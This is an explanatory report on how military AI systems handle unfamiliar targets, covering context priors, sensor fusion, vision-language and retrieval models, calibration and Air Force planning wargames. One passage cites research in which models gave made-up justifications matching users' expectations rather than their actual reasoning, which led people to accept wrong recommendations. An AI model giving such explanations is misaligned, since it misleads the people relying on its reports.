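When a model abstains, someone else has to decide, and in combat the delay can do as much harm as a wrong answer. Suppose the 10,000 inputs arrive every hour and an analyst needs 30 seconds to review each flag. Five analysts can review 600 flags an hour, which is enough for the 555 of the quiet period. When an offensive raises the number to 1,600, the queue grows by 1,000 an hour. After three hours, 3,000 images are waiting. If the analysts take them in order, a newly flagged image waits five hours, and a mobile launcher could be far away by then.

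Adding analysts would solve the problem, but the offensive would require 14 of them, and staffs have been shrinking partly because of these systems. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue, but it would do so by accepting more unfamiliar inputs when they are most common. Analysts could also review flags in order of consequence, so that a possible launcher near friendly troops comes before a possible truck far behind the lines. But that order depends partly on the classifier's own label, so a launcher mislabelled as a truck would wait longest.

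Too many flags can also make operators abandon a system. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-agent detector trained with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, which may lead it to raise so many false alarms that it is unusable on real missions. A detector for unfamiliar inputs carries the same risk if it is tuned to miss nothing.

An opponent might overload the review queue on purpose. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) explains that small deliberate changes to an image can make an unfamiliar input pass as familiar, or a familiar one look unfamiliar. An opponent in the field can rarely edit the image itself, but cheap, odd-looking additions to ordinary trucks might still produce enough flags to delay the review of real launchers.

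Planners therefore have to decide beforehand what happens to a flagged object that nobody has time to examine. The target is missed if the software removes it from the map, and the warning is lost if the software restores the classifier's original label. Keeping the object on the map as "unknown", with its position and the time of the image, preserves the warning for anyone who must act before an analyst can examine it.

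## Using surroundings, other sensors and language to identify unfamiliar objects

Researchers use "context" to mean facts from outside an object's image that change what the object is likely to be, such as its location, its movement, the time, nearby objects and readings from other sensors. Some of this information is still available when the map shows an object only as "unknown", and researchers hope it can identify the object when its appearance can't.

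### Context as a prior probability

Suppose a blurred aerial image shows a large, boxy vehicle that is either an army truck or a school bus. Army trucks produce images like this one twice as often as buses do. Bayes' rule combines that fact with the prior probability, which is how likely a truck was before anyone looked at the image:

P(truck | image) ÷ P(bus | image) = [P(truck) ÷ P(bus)] × [P(image | truck) ÷ P(image | bus)]

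The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, here 2. It depends only on the image, while the prior depends on the place.

| | Trucks among such vehicles | Odds before the image | Odds after the image | Probability of a truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor pool | 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| School car park | 2% | 1 to 49 | 2 to 49 | 4% |

The same image leads to opposite conclusions in different places, and both are sound if the percentages in the first column are right. A sharper image would make the place matter less. With a likelihood ratio of 200, the probability of a truck in the school car park would be 80%. No image can raise a prior probability of zero, so a system should not assign zero to something that is merely unusual.

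This applies the first section's correction for changed class frequencies to one place at a time, and it has the same weakness. If an army has moved its vehicles so that trucks make up 30% of the large vehicles in school car parks, the correct probability that the blurred image shows a truck is 46%, but a system using the old prior still reports 4%.

Context also cannot add a label that is missing from the list. For a new type of launcher, the list needs an entry such as "unknown military vehicle", which the surroundings can then make more probable. An unfamiliar vehicle that travels with the reload trucks of a known missile battery probably belongs to that battery. That may be all an analyst needs to know, even though the vehicle's type remains unknown.

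Movement and time can also help rule out mistaken identifications. A vehicle that drives at 80 km/h is not a bulldozer, and an object that appears in a single video frame is probably a false alarm. Unmanned Systems Technology reports that the supplier Sightline Intelligence places limits on size, motion, persistence and position around its detectors to stop errors from spreading. The description comes from the company and includes no measurements.

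### Scene models and out-of-place objects

A scene model learns which objects usually occur together, and often their usual sizes and positions as well. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measure how typical a pair of objects is with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = ln[p(*i*, *j*) ÷ (p(*i*) × p(*j*))] ÷ [−ln p(*i*, *j*)]

Here p(*i*) is the share of images that contain object *i*, and p(*i*, *j*) is the share that contain both objects. NPMI is 1 for objects that always appear together, 0 for unrelated objects and −1 for objects that never appear together. If 1,000 images include 20 with launchers, 50 with reload trucks and 10 with both, the pair occurs ten times as often as it would by chance, and its NPMI is 0.5.

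In *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022) built a model that treats each object in a photograph as a point in a network, linked to its neighbours. The model predicts an object's label from appearance and from the neighbours' labels, sizes and positions. To test it, they pasted in objects that did not belong in the photograph, such as an elephant in a living room, or enlarged objects to several times their usual size.

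| Share of objects labelled correctly | Ordinary objects | Out-of-place objects |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model of context | 77% | 69% |
| With the model of context | 98% | 30% |

Context raised accuracy by 21 percentage points for ordinary objects and lowered it by 39 points for out-of-place ones. On these figures, it raises overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 35% of objects are out of place (21 ÷ 60), which is easily true of most scenes. But a launcher hidden in a school car park is out of place, so context would make it harder to identify.

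Acharya and colleagues turned this weakness into a warning. Their system labels each object twice, once with context and once from appearance alone, and measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p_k × ln(p_k ÷ q_k)

If appearance alone gives probabilities of 90% for "truck" and 10% for "bus", and context changes them to 95% and 5%, the divergence is 0.02. If context changes them to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 1.15, and the system flags the object as out of place. An analyst can see from the flag that the surroundings determined the answer, but not which label is right.

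The method depends heavily on recognising everything else in the scene. When the researchers supplied every object's correct outline box and label, the AUROC was 0.98. It fell to 0.90 when the system had to predict the labels and to 0.77 when it also had to find the objects. On computer-generated indoor scenes from another dataset, it was 0.71 with correct labels and 0.59 with predicted ones, the latter not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

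Even the 0.98 may overstate how well the method uses context. For comparison, the researchers used low confidence as the sign of an out-of-place object, and this scored 0.043. A score so far below 0.5 means that the classifier was almost always more confident about the pasted objects than about the others, so high confidence alone would have identified them with a score of about 0.96. Something besides context must have distinguished them, perhaps their size or clear outlines.

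Newer recognition models learn similar associations without a separate scene model. Gairola and colleagues tested five kinds of model on photographs of objects with their most and least typical surrounding objects. The models scored 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower when the surrounding objects were unusual. More training data did not remove the gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, and 11.0 for a version trained on about two billion.

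Real photographs of odd pairings may be harder for other reasons, so the researchers also generated 5,523 artificial scenes in which they controlled which other objects appeared. One classifier, DINOv3, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 92% when the main object was alone, 88.6% when it appeared with four typical objects, and 48.0% with four unusual ones. People were barely affected by unusual surrounding objects. In an early version of the test, they named the main object in 98.3% of scenes when it was alone and 97.3% when it appeared with objects never found with it in the training photographs, while DINOv3 fell from 98% to 67%.

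Pasting objects into random training images largely fixed this problem on the artificial scenes. DINOv3's score on never-seen pairings rose from 62.6% to 95.0%, and to 96.1% when the researchers deliberately favoured unusual pairings. On real photographs, the same method only narrowed the gap from 5.5 to 3.9 points. A developer could likewise paste launchers into pictures of car parks, but only launchers it has images of.

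Some models do better without surroundings, as Shaya's radar networks did on new scenes. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that the model LLaVA recognised 62% of objects in full scenes and 71% with the background masked, while InternVL did better with the background present.

### Combining sensors

A second sensor is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first. An infrared camera records heat, for instance, and a microphone needs no line of sight. If the sensors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios (LR) multiply:

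odds after both reports = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂

Suppose other objects outnumber launchers 20 to 1, and that radar and infrared classifiers each label 80% of launchers and 8% of other objects as launchers. Each "launcher" label then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which is the chance of that label if the object is a launcher divided by the chance of the same label if it is something else.

| "Launcher" reported by | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a launcher |
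|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 10 | 33% |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.64 ÷ 0.0064 = 100 | 83% |
| Both, fooled by the same objects | 0.64 ÷ 0.08 = 8 | 29% |

In the last row, the enemy has put out metal decoys with heaters inside, which fool both sensors. A system that treats the sensors as independent reports 83% when the correct figure is 29%. Agreement between the sensors is slightly weaker evidence than the radar report alone, because requiring the second sensor to report "launcher" too excludes some real launchers but no decoys.

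The sensors' answers must be independent within each class, meaning that among launchers, and separately among other objects, one sensor's answer does not help predict the other's. Heavy rain that degrades two cameras breaks this condition, as does training two classifiers on the same mislabelled images. Testers can check for independence by showing both sensors the same objects. If each sensor misclassifies 8% of non-launchers, independent errors should coincide on only 0.64% of them, and a much higher rate points to a shared cause. The result applies only to the decoys and weather included in the test.

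Sensors can also appear to agree when the comparison between them does not check the measurement that is wrong. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance badly. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, point out that ordinary fusion can therefore accept a wrong distance from a laser scanner if the object still lines up with the camera image. They propose also comparing the relations between objects. If the camera image shows a van in front of a truck but the laser data place the van behind it, the system flags the conflict. Their evidence is a feasibility study on driving scenes, most of it from a simulator.

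Models that interpret images in words don't automatically gain from a second sensor either. *Thermo-VL* (2026) reports that Molmo, a general model, scored 88.7% on questions about ordinary images, 81.2% on infrared ones and 75.8% on pairs of the two. A version trained further on paired images scored 89.0% on the pairs. The three sets may contain different questions, so it is safer to compare the two models on the pairs than to compare Molmo's scores across sets.

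### Matching images to descriptions

A vision-language model learns from images and text together, so a user can define a new class in words. CLIP, the design behind many such models, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a sentence. Training on batches of captioned images adjusts both networks until each image's list points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's list and away from the other captions' lists.

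To classify a new image, the user writes a description of every candidate class. The system then computes:

P(description *k* | image) = e^(I·T_k ÷ *t*) ÷ Σ e^(I·T_j ÷ *t*)

I is the image's list of numbers and T_k is the list for description k. Both are scaled to have length 1 as vectors, so I·T_k measures their similarity. The sum runs over all the descriptions. This is softmax with a temperature, *t*, and it also assigns no probability to "none of these". With *t* = 0.01 and similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.20, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0%.

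Researchers call this zero-shot recognition because the user supplies no example images of the class. The term can mislead, because a model trained on the web was probably trained on many captioned photographs of a T-72 tank. A launcher that nobody has photographed in public is a much harder test. The exact wording of the label also matters. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, the researchers changed "BMP2" to Wikipedia's "BMP-2" to match text that was probably in the model's training data. Their model identified details of radar targets with 98% accuracy, but only after training on MSTAR images, and they left zero-shot tests for later. Three of the 11 target types came from one collection site and eight from another, so the model may also have used differences between the sites as a shortcut.

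Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues tested the approach on military vehicles in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). They used a separate detector to find the objects, because vision-language models name objects better than they locate them. The detector, YOLO-World, was given only the word "vehicle" and drew boxes around objects. Each of 13 vision-language models then named the cropped objects. The models either answered freely or chose from a list that included "novel", and the team tested both formats with and without asking the model to describe the vehicle's features first.

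The main test used 2,595 images of eight vehicle classes, taken from 1,000 to 5,000 metres away. These scores are from tests in which the models described the features and then chose from the list.

| Model | 1,000 m | 2,000 m | 3,000–5,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 73.5% | 36.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5% | 66.1% | 30.7% |
| CogVLM | 68.1% | 58.0% | 20.7% |
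| CLIP | 18.4% | 14.2% | 1.4% |

Scores above 70% at 1,000 metres are impressive for models with no training on these images. Scores fall at longer range partly because a vehicle four times as far away covers a sixteenth as many pixels through the same lens. On thermal images of road scenes, the best score was 64.9%. The free-answer scores are less trustworthy than those in the table because the researchers matched each true class to the word that a model used for it most often, so a model that consistently gave a class the wrong name could still score well.

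A third test used 200 computer-generated desert images, some with simulated rain. In one rainy image, the best model misidentified a tank as a boat, and its explanation mentioned a curved hull and the surrounding water. Such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this one is consistent with the example of the elephant in the living room.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable in general. Tests from 2026 cover newer models, although not the latest. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 20 tasks, using 10,738 satellite images of military scenes in 24 countries. It describes zero-shot performance as only moderate, with particular weakness in complex reasoning and in locating the object that a question refers to. General models often confused airports, training grounds and launch sites. If a model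 mistakes a launch site for an airport, it will apply the wrong prior when it uses the surroundings to identify each vehicle there.

*ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on about 55,000 questions about thermal images. Most models could tell a thermal image from an ordinary one, but when asked for a temperature, many gave a standard value, such as 36.8°C for a person, instead of reading it from the image. They also did worse when the researchers changed the colours used to display heat, even though the temperatures stayed the same. Extra training brought one model close to human performance on several tasks, but the researchers still judged it too unreliable for real use. The questions concerned people, so they do not measure how well the models identify vehicles by their heat.

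There is less evidence on unfamiliar targets in radar. *SARVLM* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on over a million pairs of radar images and text, and reports that it beat earlier vision-language models on 13 benchmarks, including zero-shot classification. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for 115 models and found that vision-language models built for radar did not clearly outperform those trained on a mixture of sensors, which it attributes to the shortage of labelled radar images. Training on ordinary overhead photographs teaches a model about layout and viewing from above, but not about radar reflections. The paper lists detailed target recognition and transfer to new conditions among the abilities that researchers have not tested enough.

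### Adding written rules

Neuro-symbolic systems combine learned recognition with explicit rules. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded such work through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme. The programme description, DARPA's *ANSR*, hypothesises that machine learning fails partly because it can't use contextual and background knowledge. According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), the programme's annual budget rose from $9.6 million in 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million for 2026, probably because the programme was nearly complete.

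*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) simulated a drone search for cars that matched descriptions such as "red SUV". The drone had five minutes to search a neighbourhood 500 metres square, sometimes at night or in fog, and started with estimates of how likely each car was to be in each area. Learned networks recognised the cars and their colours. A "world model" then discarded impossible detections, such as cars inside walls or high above the ground, and combined repeated sightings using Bayes' rule. A planner used the updated probabilities to decide where to search next.

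The table shows the share of cars found, with the same recognition networks throughout.

| | Without the world model | With the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard planner | 36.2% | 36.3% |
| NEUSIS planner | 40.3% | 61.8% |

A baseline with a standard detector and planner found 29.6% of the cars. The world model made reports more accurate with either planner, but it made almost no difference to the number of cars found until the drone had a planner that could act on the model's probabilities. The conditions were also favourable, because Cai and colleagues gave the system a correct map of every wall, tree and road, and the only targets were sedans and SUVs in eight colours. The experiment therefore shows that correct context helps, but it does not test the effect of incorrect context.

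Rules make errors easier to trace. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) describes a system that chooses drone landing sites by turning camera images into a list of objects and relations, then applying rules to score each site's safety. A language model drafts the rules, and experts revise them after checking which rules produced each wrong answer in simulation. But the system applies the rules as if the recognition networks' output were correct. If a rule needs three facts and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 73% of the time.

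### When context helps and when it misleads

Context improves recognition in a new place if the relation between objects and their surroundings still holds there. Physical relations usually do, because cars don't float and heavy vehicles can't cross weak bridges anywhere. Relations based on habit are less dependable. Launchers may have stayed near woods during the last campaign because of the local roads, the weather or the commander's preferences, and an opponent can change a habit on purpose. It is therefore much safer to reject a detection of a floating car than a detection of a launcher in a town.

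A system can have high overall accuracy and still fail on objects in unexpected places, because ordinary cases dominate the average. Testers should therefore use images of the same vehicles in expected and unexpected places, and measure accuracy separately for each, with and without context. If context raises accuracy in expected places and lowers it in unexpected ones, as it did for Acharya and colleagues, the system is relying on a link between object and surroundings that an opponent could exploit.

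A force can also check the relation itself. If reconnaissance teams visit 60 randomly chosen school car parks and find no military vehicles, the share of car parks that hold one is probably below 5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That result could justify a low prior, but not a zero one, and only for the area and week of the visits.

A deployed system can store two labels for each object, one made with context and one without, and check both whenever someone establishes what the object was. Only cases where the labels differ show whether context improves accuracy. If the label made with context was right in 40 of 50 such cases, context is helping with objects like those. However, the confirmed cases are not a representative sample, because a patrol is unlikely to inspect a vehicle that both labels identify as a school bus.

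## Analysing unfamiliar reports and drafting plans with language models

Much of the context that could identify an unfamiliar vehicle reaches a headquarters as text, in patrol reports, transcribed radio intercepts and local news. Software has to extract who did what, where and when from this text before it can connect a new launcher with a report of a missile unit nearby. Researchers used to build a separate program for each part of that job. A large language model, which learns to predict the next word from a huge body of text, can do all of it in one reply and then use the result to draft a plan.

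### Turning reports into linked events

Two DARPA programmes, AIDA and KAIROS, show how the earlier approach worked. *GAIA at SM-KBP 2020*, by Li, Lin and colleagues, describes a system that four American universities built for AIDA. It processed English, Russian and Spanish text, along with images and video.

GAIA first extracted entities (such as people and places) and events, using fixed lists of 179 entity types and 149 event types. It assigned related labels together because each constrains the others. For instance, if a sentence describes an attack and a death, the person who died is probably also the victim of the attack.

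GAIA then filled in each event's roles, which are often scattered over several sentences. In an example about the Oklahoma City bombing, Timothy McVeigh reserves a truck at a body shop in one sentence and pays $280.32 in another. GAIA combined them by filling the blanks in a standard sentence about who traded what to whom, for how much and where. Fixed wording loses some detail, since the system recorded a trade where the witness had described a reservation.

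Next, GAIA linked mentions of the same person or event across documents. Errors at this step combine two officers' movements in one record or split one officer's movements between two records. To limit wrong links, GAIA did not merge two mentions if each confidently matched a different entry in a reference database. It also had to link events to dates. In a test the team built, more than 78% of events had no time stated nearby, so the system inferred times from other events with the same participants.

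GAIA also recorded the source of each event, which helps to separate a government's account from those of its opponents. AIDA's main aim was to keep competing accounts separate for as long as the evidence allowed. DARPA's *Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives* explains that analysts often examine text, images and other media separately and pass on one interpretation from each. They drop the alternatives for lack of support, even when nothing contradicts them, so the combined result can look like a consensus that does not exist.

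An invented example shows the effect. Three sources bear on whether an enemy brigade is training or preparing to attack.

| | Training exercise | Attack preparation |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 60% | 40% |
| Photograph | 55% | 45% |
| Radio intercept | 5% | 95% |
| Each source's top reading only | 2 votes | 1 vote |
| All probabilities combined | 9% | 91% |

The last row assumes even starting odds and independent errors, so the odds of an exercise are (60 ÷ 40) × (55 ÷ 45) × (5 ÷ 95), or about 0.1. Passing on only the top readings reverses the conclusion.

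AIDA systems were also meant to re-examine the sources in light of each hypothesis. This can resolve an ambiguous photograph, but it can also count evidence twice. If the system reinterprets the photograph based on the hypothesis of an attack, the new reading is not independent support for that hypothesis.

DARPA's summary of the finished programme lists aims but no scores, so the evidence on performance comes from individual tests. NIST's *Streaming Multimedia Knowledge Base Population (SMKBP)* describes a task with about 100,000 items, in which systems had to report everything they could extract, not just their most confident findings. Li and colleagues write that GAIA's extraction component performed best in the 2020 evaluation, but a ranking doesn't show what share of the extracted facts were right. *MuMuQA* (2021), which both programmes helped to fund, found that machines were still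 considerably behind people on questions that required matching a news picture to its caption and article.

KAIROS added expectations about how events unfold, called schemas. DARPA (2019) gives the example of a trip to the grocery store, which has actions (payment), roles (buyer and seller) and an order (the cashier scans the items before the customer pays). DARPA's *KAIROS* notes that older systems with hand-written schemas could not scale. Teams therefore looked for ways to automate schema writing. Freedman, Hedges and Kankanamp (2024), in *Learning Event Schema Temporally and Transmodally (LESTAT)*, describe how people built a schema library with the help of language software.

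Researchers tested machine-made schemas mainly by comparing them with human ones. *The Future is not One-dimensional* (2021) measured how many events and sequences the two shared, including in scenarios with improvised bombs. *Zero-Shot On-the-Fly Event Schema Induction* (2022) used 84 kinds of complex event, for which four experts had written schemas from common sense. The paper measured how many of the experts' events the software recovered and how often it predicted the last event in a scenario.

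Both tests give software higher scores for reproducing what people already expect. That is useful when an enemy follows its usual routine, because an analyst can use a schema to work out which step to look for next. But a new tactic has no schema, and the closest existing one may fit well enough to mislead the analyst.

### Language models with retrieved documents

A language model doesn't need a fixed list of event types. An analyst can ask which units have moved towards a river since Tuesday, and the model will find, link and summarise the movements. But this week's reports were not in its training data, so the system has to put them in the prompt, the text the model receives with the question. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

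Software first splits the files into passages. It then turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and measures how similar each passage's list is to the question's, as CLIP does with images and captions. The software copies the most similar passages into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer using those passages and the patterns it learned in training.

Suppose an analyst asks on 10 May where the enemy's 4th missile battery is, and the system retrieves three passages. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

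| Passage | Date | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol report placing the 4th missile battery in woods north of the river | 3 May | 0.84 |
| News article repeating the patrol's sighting | 4 May | 0.80 |
| Captured order about the 4th battery's rations | 28 April | 0.71 |
| Intercept about "the bakers" crossing the bridge | 9 May | 0.32 |

The model's answer places the battery north of the river and cites two sources, both based on the same week-old sighting. The only current evidence is an intercept that mentions "the bakers", the battery's new code name. The search ranks it fourth and passes only the top three passages to the model. A better language model would give the same answer from those passages. The fix is to change the search so that it favours recent reports, groups those with a common origin, and retrieves more passages. Even then, the model has to link the intercept to the battery.

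The model can also invent details. GAIA's designers guarded against this by allowing the part that filled in event roles to use only words from its input:

P(next word = w) = softmax score of w, if w is in the input; otherwise 0

A rule that limits a model to names found in the report prevents it from inventing names, but it can still assign a real name to the wrong role. A general-purpose language model normally works without such a rule, so it may supply a plausible number for a unit when the report omits one. Developers can ask the model to cite a passage for every statement so that a person can check whether the passage supports it.

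A model's explanation of its answer is a weaker safeguard. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models made up justifications that matched users' expectations instead of the process behind the answer. It also cites research which found that such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

A language model can also fail more subtly, by fitting new facts into a familiar story. Fuel trucks, bridging equipment and a field hospital near a border resemble the preparations for many past invasions. A model trained on accounts of those invasions may describe the scene as preparation for another, and may even mention reconnaissance that appears in no report. David Ware of the consulting firm McKinsey made a similar point about targeting in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*,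 saying that a model trained on historical information will be biased towards it.

An analyst can apply AIDA's solution to a language model by asking for several explanations, the evidence for each, and the observation that would best separate them. For example, if a field hospital has received large supplies of blood, an exercise becomes a less likely explanation. But all the explanations come from one model, so a tactic that is new to the model may be missing from the list, just as a new launcher is missing from a classifier's labels.

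### How far to trust a model's stated confidence

A language model can attach a percentage to its answer, and researchers can measure its calibration as they would a classifier's. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured the model's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions. The expected calibration error was 0.7% after initial training on text, but 7.4% after the further training that made the model a helpful assistant.

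Calibration was far worse on very hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) asked leading models for an answer and a confidence percentage, and found calibration errors above 70%. The test included only questions that earlier models had failed. These figures do not describe current models, which are much more accurate on the test and so have less room for overconfidence. But they show that calibration depends strongly on the questions, so a good result on exams may not carry over to intelligence reports.

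Retrieval adds another difficulty because a model judges its answer against the passages in its prompt. In the missile battery example, the passages agree, and 95% confidence would be reasonable for someone who had only those passages. That percentage doesn't account for the chance that the search missed the decisive report.

### Forecasting as a test

Questions about future events are a good test of how models handle unfamiliar inputs, because no model can have learned the answers in training. Forecasts also give indirect evidence of how well calibrated recent models are. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

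Metaculus's usual score for comparing two forecasters depends on the probability that each gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(p_A ÷ p_B)

On that scale, if the bots gave the true outcome a 50% probability, a 20-point lead means the professionals gave it 61%. A lead of 0.26 points means 50.1%.

Overconfidence lowers the score sharply. A forecaster who says 99% about events that happen 80% of the time would score about 43 points per question lower than one who says 80%. The best bots, taken as a team, therefore can't be much more overconfident than the professionals. But combining ten forecasts moderates the extreme ones, so a single model could be considerably more overconfident than the team.

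The result is evidence that software built on language models can weigh new information about world events as well as skilled people can, but it is weaker evidence about how such software would perform in war. Metaculus questions have clear, checkable outcomes, and much of the relevant information is public. In a war, the location of an enemy's reserves is secret, and some reports about it may be planted. Someone also has to write a forecasting question in advance, and military surprises are often events that nobody thought to ask about.

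Opponents also react to forecasts. If a commander moves forces north because a model predicts an attack there, the enemy has a reason to attack in the south. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to guessing an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. Against someone who chooses at random, the best possible forecast gives each move a one-in-three chance, and more data can't improve it.

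A tie also shows only that the bots did about as well as people. Both teams might do badly on a question that depends on an enemy leader's private decision, and a commander would then get a faster forecast but not a more dependable one.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), battle managers (the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation) first work through a simulated fight with their normal tools. Software teams watch them, spend two weeks writing a tool for one step of the job, and test it in similar simulations with the battle managers' advice.

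| Round | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Recommending possible actions against a target | 7 times faster | No more mistakes than staff |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 16 to 400 times faster | Accounts differ |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Drafting full courses of action | Under a minute, against 19 minutes | Best tool 97% workable, staff 48% |
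| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure |

The Air Force kept the companies anonymous, and public accounts do not identify which tools used language models. The results therefore concern planning software in general.

The highest speed figure comes from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that software in DASH-2 produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. The software's rate was therefore about 400 times the staff's. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He said that recommendations came 16 times faster and that there were 30 times as many.

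Eight seconds is too short for anyone to check the plans. If an officer needed one minute to check each plan, producing and checking ten would take just over ten minutes, and the staff's 16 minutes would be only 1.6 times as long.

The officers also described the errors differently. Claude said some plans had subtle flaws that would have kept them from working. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a proposal to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Ohlund said the software's error rate was similar to that of people, and that a single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) likewise calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance".

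Both descriptions can be true, because staff also make unworkable plans. But at the same error rate, software that produces far more plans leaves officers with more bad ones to find and reject. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, officers would have to reject about 90 per problem, compared with about one in a set of three human plans.

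Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who then commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that some decisions were wrong because the Air Force had supplied no weather data. If so, the fault is easy to fix once someone notices it. Such omissions also matter in unfamiliar conditions, because these tools considered only the factors their developers had included, whereas an experienced officer thinks about clouds without a prompt. Generating more plans doesn't protect against this, since a missing factor can spoil every plan that depends on it.

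Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans in DASH-3 were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from American, Canadian and British staff. Ohlund's team saw no invented content. The simulation could not fully represent the effects of weather, so people added them by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed.

Several features of the experiment favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said that the organisers had deliberately given the staff problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. The staff had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents and work with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten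 the narrative documents so that its software could process them. The 97% is the best result among several tools. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The scenario was unfamiliar to the software too, so the result shows that a tool can plan well with new facts if it receives them in a clean and complete form. It does not show how well the tool would plan if reports were missing or an enemy had supplied false ones.

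The next experiment, MASH, passed the output of one company's tool to another's. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), one captain said that his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single task had taken a week earlier. The team had also had a week's practice, which probably accounts for some of the gain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund saying that analysis of the data was still under way. The error rate matters more for a chain of tools than for a single tool, because if the first tool misidentifies a target, the later ones assign a weapon to it and then produce a plan. A later round added changes in the rules of engagement during the fight. Henley describes that round in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* but gives no speed or accuracy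 figures.

### When commanders should use them

These tools may help because, as Probasco and colleagues point out, commanders must combine changing information about their own forces, the enemy, terrain and weather, and waiting for complete information can make a decision too late. The existing alternatives are imperfect too, since few of the older mathematical models of battle that aren't based on physics have ever been adequately validated. Software can also suggest options that staff would overlook. One sergeant in DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that he would automatically have sent a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate an object, when a satellite might have done so without risking a crew.

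CSET's 2025 report on military decision-making accepts this potential but advises commanders to limit what they use such systems for. It also warns about using them in new settings, which is consistent with the evidence from sensors. Probasco and colleagues, whose paper sets out the same framework, give the example of models that predicted shopping and traffic well until the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. Software built to gauge public mood from one dialect of Arabic may likewise fail on another.

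CSET is particularly cautious about predictions of human behaviour. Uprisings do not follow known physical laws as missiles do, and researchers have at most a few hundred examples to study, whereas weather forecasters have vast numbers of past observations. Researchers can also infer people's intentions only from what they say and do. Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend that a system report, for example, that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same three warning signs, rather than that "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". An analyst can then ask how many cases there were and whether the current one resembles them.

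Language models raise a separate concern because they will attempt almost any task. Companies have demonstrated assistants that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a drone. Testers can't validate such an open-ended range of uses, and a conversational style encourages users to treat the system as a companion and use it for tasks no one has tested. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it is practical to start with narrow tasks because officers still have a good sense of what the answer should look like and can notice a bad one.

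Gaps in the data add to the risk. A unit with poor communications may go unrecorded, and the system may have the least information about the most capable enemy. CSET suggests that traditional analysis can be more valuable when data are scarce, because an analyst can draw on a richer understanding of the particular case.

CSET also expects the organisations that use these tools to cause problems. Stress can strengthen automation bias and people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. If planning becomes faster, headquarters may cut staff or demand more decisions, which would remove the time for the checks that made the tool safe to use.

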